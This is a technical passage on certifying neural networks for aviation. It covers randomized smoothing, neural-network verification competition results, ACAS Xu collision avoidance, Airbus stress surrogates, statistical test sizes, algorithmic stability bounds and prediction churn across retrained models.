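With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2 and the certified radius is about 0.5. This radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so the radius covers changes of up to about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 in every number at once.

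Engineers can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee is probabilistic. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, an engineer can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that p is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 0.80. A million copies in full agreement would raise the radius only to 1.09. At this confidence level, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong.

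Randomized smoothing assumes nothing about the inside of the network, so the network's size affects only the running time. However, the certificate applies to the smoothed model, so a manufacturer who wants to rely on it in flight has to run the network on many noisy copies of each input. The original classifier also has to perform well on noisy images, which usually requires training on them.

### How large a network can the provers handle?

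The best evidence for exact solvers and bound propagation comes from an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools, which the organisers ran on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

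The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with splitting. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results vary widely between tasks:

| Task | Parameters per network | Change to the input | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advisories | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 139 | 47 | 0 |
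| Photographs, VGG-16 network | 138 million | From one pixel to all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | Every pixel, five sizes of change | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. In some of the VGG-16 problems only one pixel changes, so most neurons cannot switch between on and off. Transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU, and the transformer benchmark uses networks cut down to two or three layers and excludes the easy cases. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are almost all +1 or −1.

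How many images can be certified also depends on how the network was trained. One benchmark uses networks trained to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, one of these networks classifies 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0 per cent against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For changes of up to 8/255, a network trained for this larger radius gets 57.2 per cent right, with 35.5 per cent certified. Training for certification therefore sacrifices some ordinary accuracy. Across six such networks, α,β-CROWN gave no result for about 5 per cent of the images, even with 1,000 seconds per image.

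An assessor who accepts a proof also has to trust the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from the tool NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from the competition's winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while the next best tool reported 123. Some of ACT's proofs may be false, and the errors could have gone unnoticed because the designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

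Rounding also remains a problem. The organisers check each counterexample by running the network in one fixed software environment, and they acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results in other environments. A proof about the trained model may therefore not hold for the inference model on the flight computer. The ISO/IEC draft recommends a statistical check after any change of arithmetic, to confirm that the deployed network still meets the thresholds set earlier.

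### Collision avoidance: ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

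Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Certification of earlier collision-avoidance logic included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered simulation insufficient because a network accepts a continuous range of inputs and could fail on inputs between those simulated. They formulated ten properties. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead under specified conditions, and Reluplex proved it for all 42 networks tested. Another limits the clear-of-conflict score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours total and timed out on four.

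The counterexamples showed that one property failed because a network's advice differed from the table, a real fault that the developers planned to correct by retraining. Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option when the intruder is far away, and it failed on 35 networks. In this case the requirement was wrong. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so they can prefer a turn even when the intruder is far away, and the developers judged this acceptable.

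Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness at five points of one network. At the point that needed the most time, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. The same δ applies to distances, angles and speeds, so an assessor would have to convert it into feet, degrees and knots before comparing it with real sensor errors.

In the 2026 competition, three tools decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem, including the one property that Reluplex could not decide at all. These proofs cover single advisories, not whole encounters. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analyzed encounters in which each turn affects the next input and found the system unsafe, even assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

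More recent work changes the design to rely less on the proof. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) combines a small network with a provably correct lookup table. It compares network architectures to find the smallest combined system that meets EASA's requirements by construction.

### Aircraft stress: the Airbus surrogates

Maintenance schedules often assume that all aircraft in a fleet have had similarly demanding flights, which means replacing many parts too early. Scheduling maintenance for each aircraft separately requires an estimate of the stress on its parts, but the usual simulations are too slow. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) studies surrogates, which are networks that imitate such a simulation. The networks studied were research prototypes that compute 81 stresses from 216 loads, through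 two hidden layers of 165 neurons.

The Airbus team uses "local stability" to mean input robustness for numerical outputs. Each load may vary by up to 5 per cent of its value. A stress of up to 10 units may then change by at most 1 unit, and a larger stress by at most 5 per cent. All 81 outputs must meet these limits.

The team checked 1,000 test points in three stages. First, an adversarial attack searched for violations by repeatedly adjusting the loads in the direction that changes a stress most. Where it found none, bound propagation tried to prove that none existed. An exact solver, which expresses the network as a mixed-integer linear program, then checked the points that were still undecided. For a network trained for 2 epochs (passes through the training data), the attack found violations at 442 points, bound propagation ruled them out at 554 and the solver ruled them out at the last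 4. The three stages took 16.6 seconds on an Apple M2 Pro computer, compared with 267 seconds for the solver alone. For a network trained for 500 epochs, the attack found violations at 448 points, bound propagation ruled them out at 529 and the solver at 23. This took 320 seconds, compared with 1,091 seconds for the solver alone.

The method worked well, but about 44 per cent of the points failed, and longer training did not help. Part of the reason may be the requirement itself. If one load adds 100 units of stress and another removes 80, the stress is 20. If the first load rises by 5 per cent and the second falls by 5 per cent, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, an increase of 45 per cent. Even a perfect simulation would fail the test at such a point. The limits are also uneven. A stress of 9 may change by 1 unit but a stress of 11 by only 0.55, and nearly all the violations were at stresses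 above 10. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits and including stability in the training objective.

The 1,000 points follow the distribution of the training data, and the team acknowledges that the proofs do not cover the space between them. The proofs give certainty about the neighbourhood of each point and a statistical estimate for the rest of the operating domain.

### Measurement without proof

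Manufacturers have to rely on tests when the camera network is full-size or the disturbance has no formula. The ISO/IEC draft describes several measures, three of which directly give a pass or fail.

A tester can measure robustness as the drop in performance between expected and unexpected conditions, using the same metric for both. For example, one of the traffic-sign networks in VNN-COMP was trained on German signs and recognises 96.5 per cent of them, but only 88.2 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.5 per cent of Chinese signs, even though its developers had removed sign types that Germany lacks from the Belgian and Chinese sets. If the permitted drop were 10 percentage points, the network would pass in Belgium and fail in China. The tester cannot tell from these figures whether the cause is the design of the signs, the cameras or the mix of signs in each collection.

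**Failure rate on targeted perturbations.** The tester applies a known change to each input and counts how often the model responds wrongly. For the runway detector, the test might add haze to 2,000 images and count those in which the box moves more than 10 pixels. If 30 do, the failure rate is 1.5 per cent. The test compares two outputs of the same model, so it does not need the correct answers and can use large amounts of unlabelled footage. It also detects changes that cancel out in an average score.

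The **estimated probability of violation** is the estimated chance that a random change from a stated distribution breaks the property. The tester sets a critical probability in advance and accepts the model if the estimate is lower. Simple sampling is inefficient when violations are very rare, and for these cases the draft refers to multi-level splitting. The tester first finds changes that reduce the margin a little, then searches among those for changes that reduce it further, and so on. If one sample in ten passes each of six levels, the estimated probability is one in a million, although no level needed more than a few thousand samples. The draft notes that such estimates, unlike formal proofs, are not sound.

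In each case the organisation has to choose the threshold before the test and justify it from the task, the domain and good practice. The draft gives no numerical thresholds. It requires tests of meaningful combinations of disturbances as well as single ones, so a detector that passes separate tests with haze and low sun still needs a test with both.

### What 30,000 tests without a failure show

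Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a detector fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent random tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a detector with p = 1/10,000 must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing them all:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

About 30,000 tests without a failure are therefore enough. If one test fails, the manufacturer needs about 47,400 in total to support the same claim. The number of failure-free tests needed is roughly 3 divided by the target failure rate, so a target of one in a billion would need about 3 billion.

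The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent. Thirty thousand video frames from ten landings show only ten runways in ten kinds of weather, and the system's results on frames from the same landing are likely to be correlated. The tests also have to reflect the conditions of actual use and how often each occurs, which nobody knows exactly before the system enters service.

Even a perfect sample supports a claim only about the average failure rate. A combination of low sun and wet tarmac might occur in 1 of 50,000 images and always defeat the detector. A random sample of 30,000 images would have about a 55 per cent chance of containing no example of it. The claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 would still be correct, but the detector would miss the runway for every aircraft that met this combination.

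The calculation does not cover hostile inputs, because an attacker does not choose at random. If one in a million small changes to an image defeats the detector, 30,000 random changes will miss all of them about 97 times in 100, while an attack that follows the model's gradients may find one in a few steps. The Airbus team found that 20 steps per attack were enough to expose every unstable point. Before that, Airbus had assessed stability by random sampling, which Ducoffe and colleagues describe as partial and computationally intensive.

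### Are small changes to pixels the right ones to test?

A common objection to robustness certificates is that real cameras rarely produce the changes the certificates cover. For example, a certificate may cover independent changes of up to 2 levels in each pixel, but haze alters all the pixels together and by much more.

A simple model of haze blends each pixel with a uniform grey. If x is the clear image, g the grey and t the density, then

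x′ = (1 − t)x + tg

With g = 0.6 and t = 0.2, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.12, or about 31 levels out of 255, far more than the 2 or 8 levels in the CIFAR-10 results. A box wide enough to include this image would also include countless patterns that haze never produces, and a proof for the whole box would almost certainly fail. But the hazy images lie on a single line, because only t varies. An engineer can add the blending formula as an extra layer in front of the network and let the solver vary t alone. The solver then applies the same mathematics as before to a much smaller region.

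Several VNN-COMP benchmarks do something similar with a second network that generates images. One uses it to shear handwritten digits. Six tools decided all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to 8. Another benchmark tests a controller that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The generator produces the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The property requires the steering output to stay close to that of a simpler linear model. Nine tools decided all 60 problems, proving 59. These proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which exclude wet tarmac if the generator never learned to produce it.

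Geometric changes are harder to certify at a realistic size. In a benchmark on indoor robots, the camera moves or turns slightly and the network must still recognise the object. The best tools proved 93 of 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6. However, the movements are of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is less than vibration alone would move most cameras. The benchmark also replaces the true set of images with a larger set, a box around them, so some counterexamples may be images that no camera movement would produce.

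The certified changes to sensor readings are already large enough to be useful. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from a series of sensor measurements. The robustness problems change 2 to 16 inputs by 5 to 40 per cent. Other problems concern properties such as whether the estimate moves in the right direction as readings change. Seven tools decided all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples.

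Small changes are still worth testing separately, because electronic noise is small and attackers prefer changes that people will not notice. For weather, the evidence is more likely to come from measured failure rates than from proofs, because the blending formula describes uniform haze, while real fog is thicker in the distance and often patchy. A proof for every density t would not apply to a fog bank that hides only the far end of the runway.

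## When is a learning algorithm stable?

A robustness certificate no longer applies once the manufacturer retrains the runway detector, even if the manufacturer only removes one mislabelled image from the training data. Learning theorists have studied the effect of such deletions since the 1970s, mainly because it helps predict how well a model will perform on new data. They measure this effect with algorithmic stability, which has several exact definitions.

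### Uniform stability

The strictest common version comes from Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*. Let S be a training set of n examples and S∖i the same set without example i. A training algorithm A has uniform stability β if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S∖i), z)| ≤ β for every S, every i and every z

where ℓ is the loss and z is any input with its correct answer. A smaller β means a more stable algorithm. Replacing an example amounts to removing one and adding another, so it changes the loss by at most 2β.

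Suppose the model is a single number, the average of n measurements between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance to a new measurement. Removing one measurement moves the average by at most 1/n, so β is at most 1/n. At the other extreme, an algorithm could store its training images with their correct answers and give one default answer for every other image. Removing an image can raise the loss on that image from 0 to 1, so β = 1.

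Uniform stability is hard to achieve because it must hold for every training set and every input, including those that will never occur in practice. Weaker versions use averages. Hypothesis stability, for example, limits the average change in loss over random training sets and inputs. The difference is large for the nearest-neighbour method, which labels an input by a majority vote of the k most similar training examples. With k = 5 and n = 10,000, removing one example can change the label of a random input only if that example was among the input's five nearest, which has a probability of 0.05 per cent. But where the vote is 3 to 2, removing one of the five can reverse the label, so the uniform β is 1 when answers are scored only as right or wrong. *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error* (2013) calls uniform stability too restrictive because several natural algorithms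 violate it.

An even weaker version, error stability, limits only the change in the model's overall expected error. Two detectors that miss different runways equally often would satisfy it.

### Why a small β limits the gap between training and test error

The loss of the model A(S) at a fresh example z′, drawn from the same source as the training data, is on average the test error. If we replace example i in the training set with z′ and retrain, z′ becomes an ordinary training example, so the new model's loss at z′ is on average the training error. The expected gap between the two errors therefore equals the average change in loss at z′ from this replacement, which is at most 2β.

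The stability argument does not use the size of the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts it with older theory, which bounds the generalization gap for every model in a family at once. The older approach gives no useful bound for a family of networks large enough to fit arbitrary labels, but the training procedure may still choose models that depend little on any single example.

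A manufacturer has one training set, so the average over many is not enough. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that replacing one example changes the gap itself by at most 4β + M/n, where M is the largest possible loss. A quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent examples is nearly always close to its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

test error ≤ training error + 2β + (4nβ + M) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

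For n = 10,000, β = 1/n, losses between 0 and 1 and 95 per cent confidence, the square root is √(ln 20 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0122. The gap is then at most

0.0002 + (4 + 1) × 0.0122 ≈ 0.061

The constants depend on the definition of uniform stability, which many later papers base on replacing a training example instead of removing one. If the limit for replacement is 1/n, the same proof gives β + (2nβ + M) × 0.0122, or about 0.037.

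For comparison, a separate test set of 10,000 images would give a margin of error of 0.012 at the same confidence, whatever the training algorithm. An assessor with plenty of test data therefore learns more from the test than from the stability bound. The bound is more useful when data are too scarce to set some aside for testing, and for identifying which features of training make a model generalise. Both figures hold only if new data come from the same source as the old, so neither applies to a detector trained in summer and used in winter.

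The bound also weakens quickly as β grows. With β = 0.01 and the same 10,000 examples, it guarantees only that the gap is at most 4.9, although no loss can exceed 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because it is true but gives no information.

### Regularization

Regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the quantity that training minimises:

average loss + λ‖w‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Consider a model whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. Assume that the inputs have length at most κ and that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and changes by at most σ per unit of output. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that

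β ≤ σ²κ² / (2λn)

Without the penalty, the training objective may be almost flat near its minimum, so a small change in slope can move the minimum a long way. The penalty gives the objective a curvature of at least 2λ in every direction. Removing one example changes the slope by at most σκ/n, so the minimum moves by at most that change divided by the curvature, or σκ/(2λn). Multiplying this distance by κ gives the largest change in output, and multiplying that result by σ gives the largest change in loss.

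With σ = κ = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.5 gives β = 1/n, as in the worked case. A penalty of λ = 0.01 gives β = 50/n and raises the bound for 10,000 examples to about 2.5, which is vacuous. A stronger penalty lowers β but makes the model fit its training data less closely, and a model that ignored the data altogether would have β = 0.

### Stochastic gradient descent

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its weights, and developers usually stop training before it reaches an exact minimum. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, therefore analysed the training steps rather than the final minimum. Stochastic gradient descent picks one training example at a time and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on it. Imagine two runs with the same starting weights and the same sequence of picks, on training sets that differ in one example.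 Let α be the step size, and let the loss change by at most L per unit of distance between weights. For a smooth, convex loss and steps that are not too large, the argument goes as follows:

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, the picked example is the same in both sets. Such a step never moves the two runs further apart.
2. With probability 1/n, the runs pick the example that differs. Each moves by at most αL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αL.
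3. The expected growth per step is therefore at most 2αL/n, and after T steps the expected distance is at most 2αLT/n.
4. The expected change in loss is at most L times this distance, or 2αL²T/n.

With L = 1, α = 0.01 and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.02 after one pass through the data, 0.2 after ten, and 1 after fifty, at which point it is vacuous. If a penalty gives the loss a curvature of at least μ in every direction, each step that both runs take on the same example brings them closer together. The limit is then 2L²/(μn), regardless of how long training lasts.

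Without convexity, a shared step can push the runs apart, by a factor of up to 1 + αs, where s measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. An early difference could therefore grow exponentially. Hardt and colleagues control this growth in two ways. The probability that the differing example comes up in the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, so the runs usually stay identical for some time. They also assume that step t has size at most c/t, so the remaining steps are small by the time the runs separate. For losses between 0 and 1, the resulting limit is

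(1 + 1/(sc)) / (n − 1) × (2cL²)^(1/(sc+1)) × T^(sc/(sc+1))

For n = 10,000 and ten passes, with c = L = 1, the formula gives 0.09 if s = 1 but 4.1 if s = 10. Nobody knows a reliable value of s for a full-size camera network, and adversarial training can increase it. The formula still helps explain why some common techniques work. Weight decay counteracts s, while gradient clipping and dropout reduce the effective L.

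Hardt and colleagues also trained pairs of real networks with the same random seed on data sets that differed in one example. The distance between the two networks' weights grew less than proportionally with the number of training steps, even where the theory allows exponential growth, so the bounds are pessimistic. Halving the step size roughly halved the gap between training and test error. When the differing example came at the very start of training, the weights could diverge much faster, most clearly on the large image collection ImageNet.

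### Sharper bounds since 2018

The 2002 bound is useful only when β shrinks about as fast as 1/n, and many training methods are less stable than that. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) gave the first bound that still goes to zero when γ, the uniform stability for replacement, shrinks only as fast as 1/√n. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) improved that bound, and *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed the last factor that grew with log n. The table omits constants and takes the largest loss as 1.

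| Result | Limit on the gap | If γ = 1/√n, at fixed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (γ√n + 1/√n) × √log(1/δ) | Does not shrink |
| Feldman and Vondrak, 2018 | (√γ + 1/√n) × √log(1/δ) | Shrinks as n^(−1/4) |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ × log n × log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | Shrinks as (log n)²/√n |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ × log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | Shrinks as 1/√n |

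*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) shows that no further improvement of this kind is possible, by constructing a uniformly stable learner whose gap reaches the 2026 limit, up to a constant, at every usual confidence level. The learner is artificial, with a number of input features that grows exponentially with n, but it proves that any better guarantee must use more information about the algorithm than γ and the largest loss.

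The omitted constants matter at realistic sample sizes. For a million examples and γ = 0.001, the 2026 result gives a limit of about 0.28 at 95 per cent confidence, while the 2002 argument gives 2.45. But for 10,000 examples and γ = 1/n, the 2026 result gives about 0.09, which is worse than the 0.037 from the 2002 argument.

### Deep networks

Deep networks often fit their training data perfectly and still generalise well. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the classical stability bounds can be vacuous for these networks. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) attributes this to the constant L, which must hold for all possible weights. No such value is available for non-convex losses. Some recent proofs cover particular cases. For example, *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for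 Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Overparameterized Models* (2025) gives bounds for deep networks trained by a Gauss–Newton method.

Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, replace the general constants with a computation on the actual data. They find that the analytical bounds are vacuous even for small networks. Their method resembles the bound propagation that engineers use for changed inputs, but applies it to training. For each weight, the program keeps a range guaranteed to contain every value the weight could take if up to k training examples were replaced. From these ranges it computes how much the loss could change. Another theorem turns the result for one data set into a limit on the expected gap for all data sets from the same source.

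The limits were orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods. A rival method estimates the constants numerically, and on a toy problem its values repeatedly fell below the true gap, so they were not valid bounds. The computed ranges still widen with each layer and training step, until the limits become vacuous again. Larger batches and stronger gradient clipping delay this. For ImageNet and language models, the experiments trained only a classification head on top of a finished network. The main guarantee also concerns the average gap over possible training sets, but an assessor needs to know the gap for the specific model that will fly.

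### Testing for algorithmic stability

*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that testing can establish little about an algorithm's stability without assumptions about the algorithm or the data. A manufacturer might run such a test, instead of proving stability, by leaving out a training example, retraining and comparing the outputs. The paper uses an average-case definition of stability, in which removing one example changes the prediction for a random input by more than ε with probability at most δ.

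Suppose δ is 5 per cent and the tester accepts at most a 5 per cent risk of passing an unstable algorithm. If there is only enough data for one training set, even an algorithm whose predictions never change has at most about a 5.3 per cent chance of passing. To be sure of passing, it needs either about 59 independent training sets and at least as many training runs, or a tester who tries essentially every possible value of the data, which is infeasible for images. These limits apply to testers who can run the algorithm but not analyse it. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker avoid them because their program follows each training step.

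### Differential privacy and replicability

Two related properties restrict the trained model itself rather than only its loss. Differential privacy comes from data protection, where the aim is to prevent anyone from working out from a model whether a particular person's record was in the training set. A randomised algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set E of possible models,

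P(A(S) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) ∈ E) + δ

The probabilities come from the algorithm's randomness, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5 per cent of its value. If losses are between 0 and 1, the expected loss at any point therefore changes by at most e^ε − 1 + δ, which is 0.105 here. So differential privacy implies uniform stability in the averaged sense that Hardt and colleagues use.

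Differential privacy limits how far the distribution of possible models shifts when one training record changes, but it does not imply that two runs give similar models. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise during training, and with different seeds this noise makes the models differ.

Replicability allows a much larger change to the data. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, introduced it under the name "reproducibility" and later changed the term to match official usage in computing. An algorithm is ρ-replicable if

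P(A(S, r) ≠ A(S′, r)) ≤ ρ

where S and S′ are two completely separate samples from the same source and r is a random string that both runs share. The two models must be identical, not merely similar, except with probability ρ.

For example, two laboratories might estimate the same average as 0.4998 and 0.5003. Both then round to the nearest point on a grid with a spacing of 0.01, whose starting position comes from the shared string. They get the same answer unless a rounding boundary falls between their estimates, which has a probability of 0.0005/0.01, or 5 per cent. Rounding adds an error of up to 0.005. If the grid were fixed in advance and the true average lay on a boundary, the laboratories would disagree about half the time.

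*On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) notes that for some learning tasks no replicable algorithm exists without a shared seed. *Approximate Replicability in Learning* (2025) relaxes the requirement from identical to nearly identical outputs. Estimating an average then no longer requires shared randomness, but learning classifiers still does for all but the simplest families.

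### From losses to decisions

A pilot acts on the detector's decision, not its loss. Bousquet and Elisseeff noted in 2002 that if the loss is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, β, the largest change in loss from removing one training example, can only be 0 or 1. It is 0 only if removing an example never makes a right label wrong or a wrong label right. They therefore apply the theory to the score behind the label. If removing one example changes every score by at most 0.001, a decision cannot change when its top two scores differ by more than 0.002, but it can change when they are 0.5004 and 0.4996.

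Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, measured how removing one training image changes a classifier's labels on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They trained a network on 60,000 images and then trained 500 more, each without one of the images. For the least stable of the 10,000 test images, all 500 networks gave a different label from the first network. Averaging the scores of 1,000 networks, each trained on a random half of the data, made most labels more stable, but the least stable image's label still changed in 96.6 per cent of cases.

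The remedy that worked combined this averaging with a rule that returns more than one label when the scores are nearly tied. Classifiers trained on the original and reduced training sets then had at least one label in common for every test image. The rule returned 1.018 labels on average, and it returned only the correct label for 88.6 per cent of the images, compared with 87.9 per cent for the single network. An aircraft system that used such a classifier would need a safe response when it returned two labels, such as "runway" and "taxiway".

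In practice, retraining also changes more than one example. If replacing one of 10,000 examples changes the loss by at most 1/10,000, replacing 5 per cent of them changes it by at most 0.05. If all of them are replaced, the limit is 1, which is no constraint when the loss lies between 0 and 1.

The seed is a separate problem. Luo and Barber's definition uses the same seed for both models, and Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker hold it fixed throughout. Hardt and colleagues average over it, which can hide large differences between individual runs. None of these definitions covers a change of hardware. EASA's objective on learning algorithms also covers the seed and settings, so a proof that β is small would meet only part of it. For the rest, developers have to train the model several times and count how often the decisions differ.

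## How much do decisions change when a model is retrained?

Suppose the manufacturer retrains the runway detector and its test accuracy stays at 95 per cent. The old and new versions may still disagree on between 0 and 10 per cent of the test images. Developers have to compare the two versions image by image to find the actual figure.

### Churn and its limits

Churn is the share of inputs on which two versions of a model give different decisions. Let e_A and e_B be the error rates of versions A and B on the same images.

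1. If both versions are right about an image, they agree. Every disagreement therefore involves at least one error, so churn cannot exceed e_A + e_B.
2. If A makes more errors than B, then A must be wrong and B right on at least a share e_A − e_B of the images. The versions disagree on all of these.

Together these give

|e_A − e_B| ≤ churn ≤ e_A + e_B

Two models that each have an error rate of 5 per cent can differ on between 0 and 10 per cent of decisions. In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues (2024) give the example of an update that raises accuracy from 90 to 91 per cent, which can change between 1 and 19 per cent of decisions. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an illustration in which two language models trained with different seeds are each 60 per cent accurate but agree on only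 20 per cent of the items, the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy.

Real pairs of versions usually fall well inside the limits because some inputs are hard for every version. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which two independently trained networks disagreed about as often as each one made a mistake. For the detector, this would mean churn of about 5 per cent.

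Churn counts every changed decision, whether the change corrects an error or introduces one. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls an input a negative flip if the old version got it right and the new one gets it wrong, and a positive flip if the reverse happens. The gain in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative flips. For example, if the detector's accuracy rises from 95 to 96 per cent, 3 per cent of inputs may be positive flips and 2 per cent negative flips.

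Papers divide the number of negative flips by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* divides by all inputs, which gives 2 per cent here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the inputs that the old version got right, which gives 2/95, or 2.1 per cent. The two figures differ more when the old version is less accurate. If it had been right on only 30 per cent of the images, the second figure would be 6.7 per cent. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) also divides by the new version's errors. By that measure, half of the new detector's errors are ones the old detector did not make.

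### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Churn compares two finished models. A developer may also want to know how much depends on the choice of one model when many others would have scored about as well. Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from the most accurate model of a given type and consider every model of that type whose error rate is at most ε higher. They define two measures:

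- **Discrepancy** is the largest churn between the baseline and any single one of these competitors.
- **Ambiguity** is the share of inputs on which at least one competitor disagrees with the baseline.

Discrepancy can be at most 2e + ε, the sum of the two models' maximum error rates, where e is the baseline's error rate. Ambiguity can be much higher. In an example by Marx and colleagues, 100 points form four groups of 25, and a linear classifier can get any three groups right but never all four. Four classifiers therefore tie for best, each wrong on a different group. Any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50 per cent. But for every point, some competitor disagrees with the baseline, so ambiguity is 100 per cent.

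The same paper measured both on ProPublica's reoffending data, which the news organisation collected to examine COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. A linear model only 1 per cent less accurate than the best one gave conflicting predictions for over 17 per cent of people, and the choice among such models could change the prediction for 44 per cent. If a court ignored every prediction that a competing model contradicts, it would have to decide 44 per cent of cases without the model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) likewise interprets ambiguity as the rate at which a cautious system would abstain.

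Both measures describe worst cases because they come from a search for the competing models that disagree most, which ordinary retraining does not involve. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the problem may be far less severe than worst-case analysis suggests, because even when many equally accurate models exist, they can make mostly the same predictions.

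Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the test inputs on which models that perform almost equally well disagree often include most of the inputs whose predictions change when the model is updated with new data. A developer can therefore identify many of the decisions vulnerable to an update before the first version enters service.

### Where the differences come from

A training run contains several kinds of randomness. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) separated them by giving each source its own seed. For each source, they trained the network 100 times, varying that seed and holding the others fixed. Their main network had 14 layers and classified 90.0 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

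Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.7 per cent of the images when only their starting weights differed, 10.6 per cent when only the order of the training examples differed, and 10.7 per cent when only the random cropping and flipping of images differed. Even with every seed fixed, they disagreed on 10.5 per cent because of a graphics-processor library that gives up exact repeatability for speed. Combining all sources gave 10.7 per cent, no more than changing the starting weights alone.

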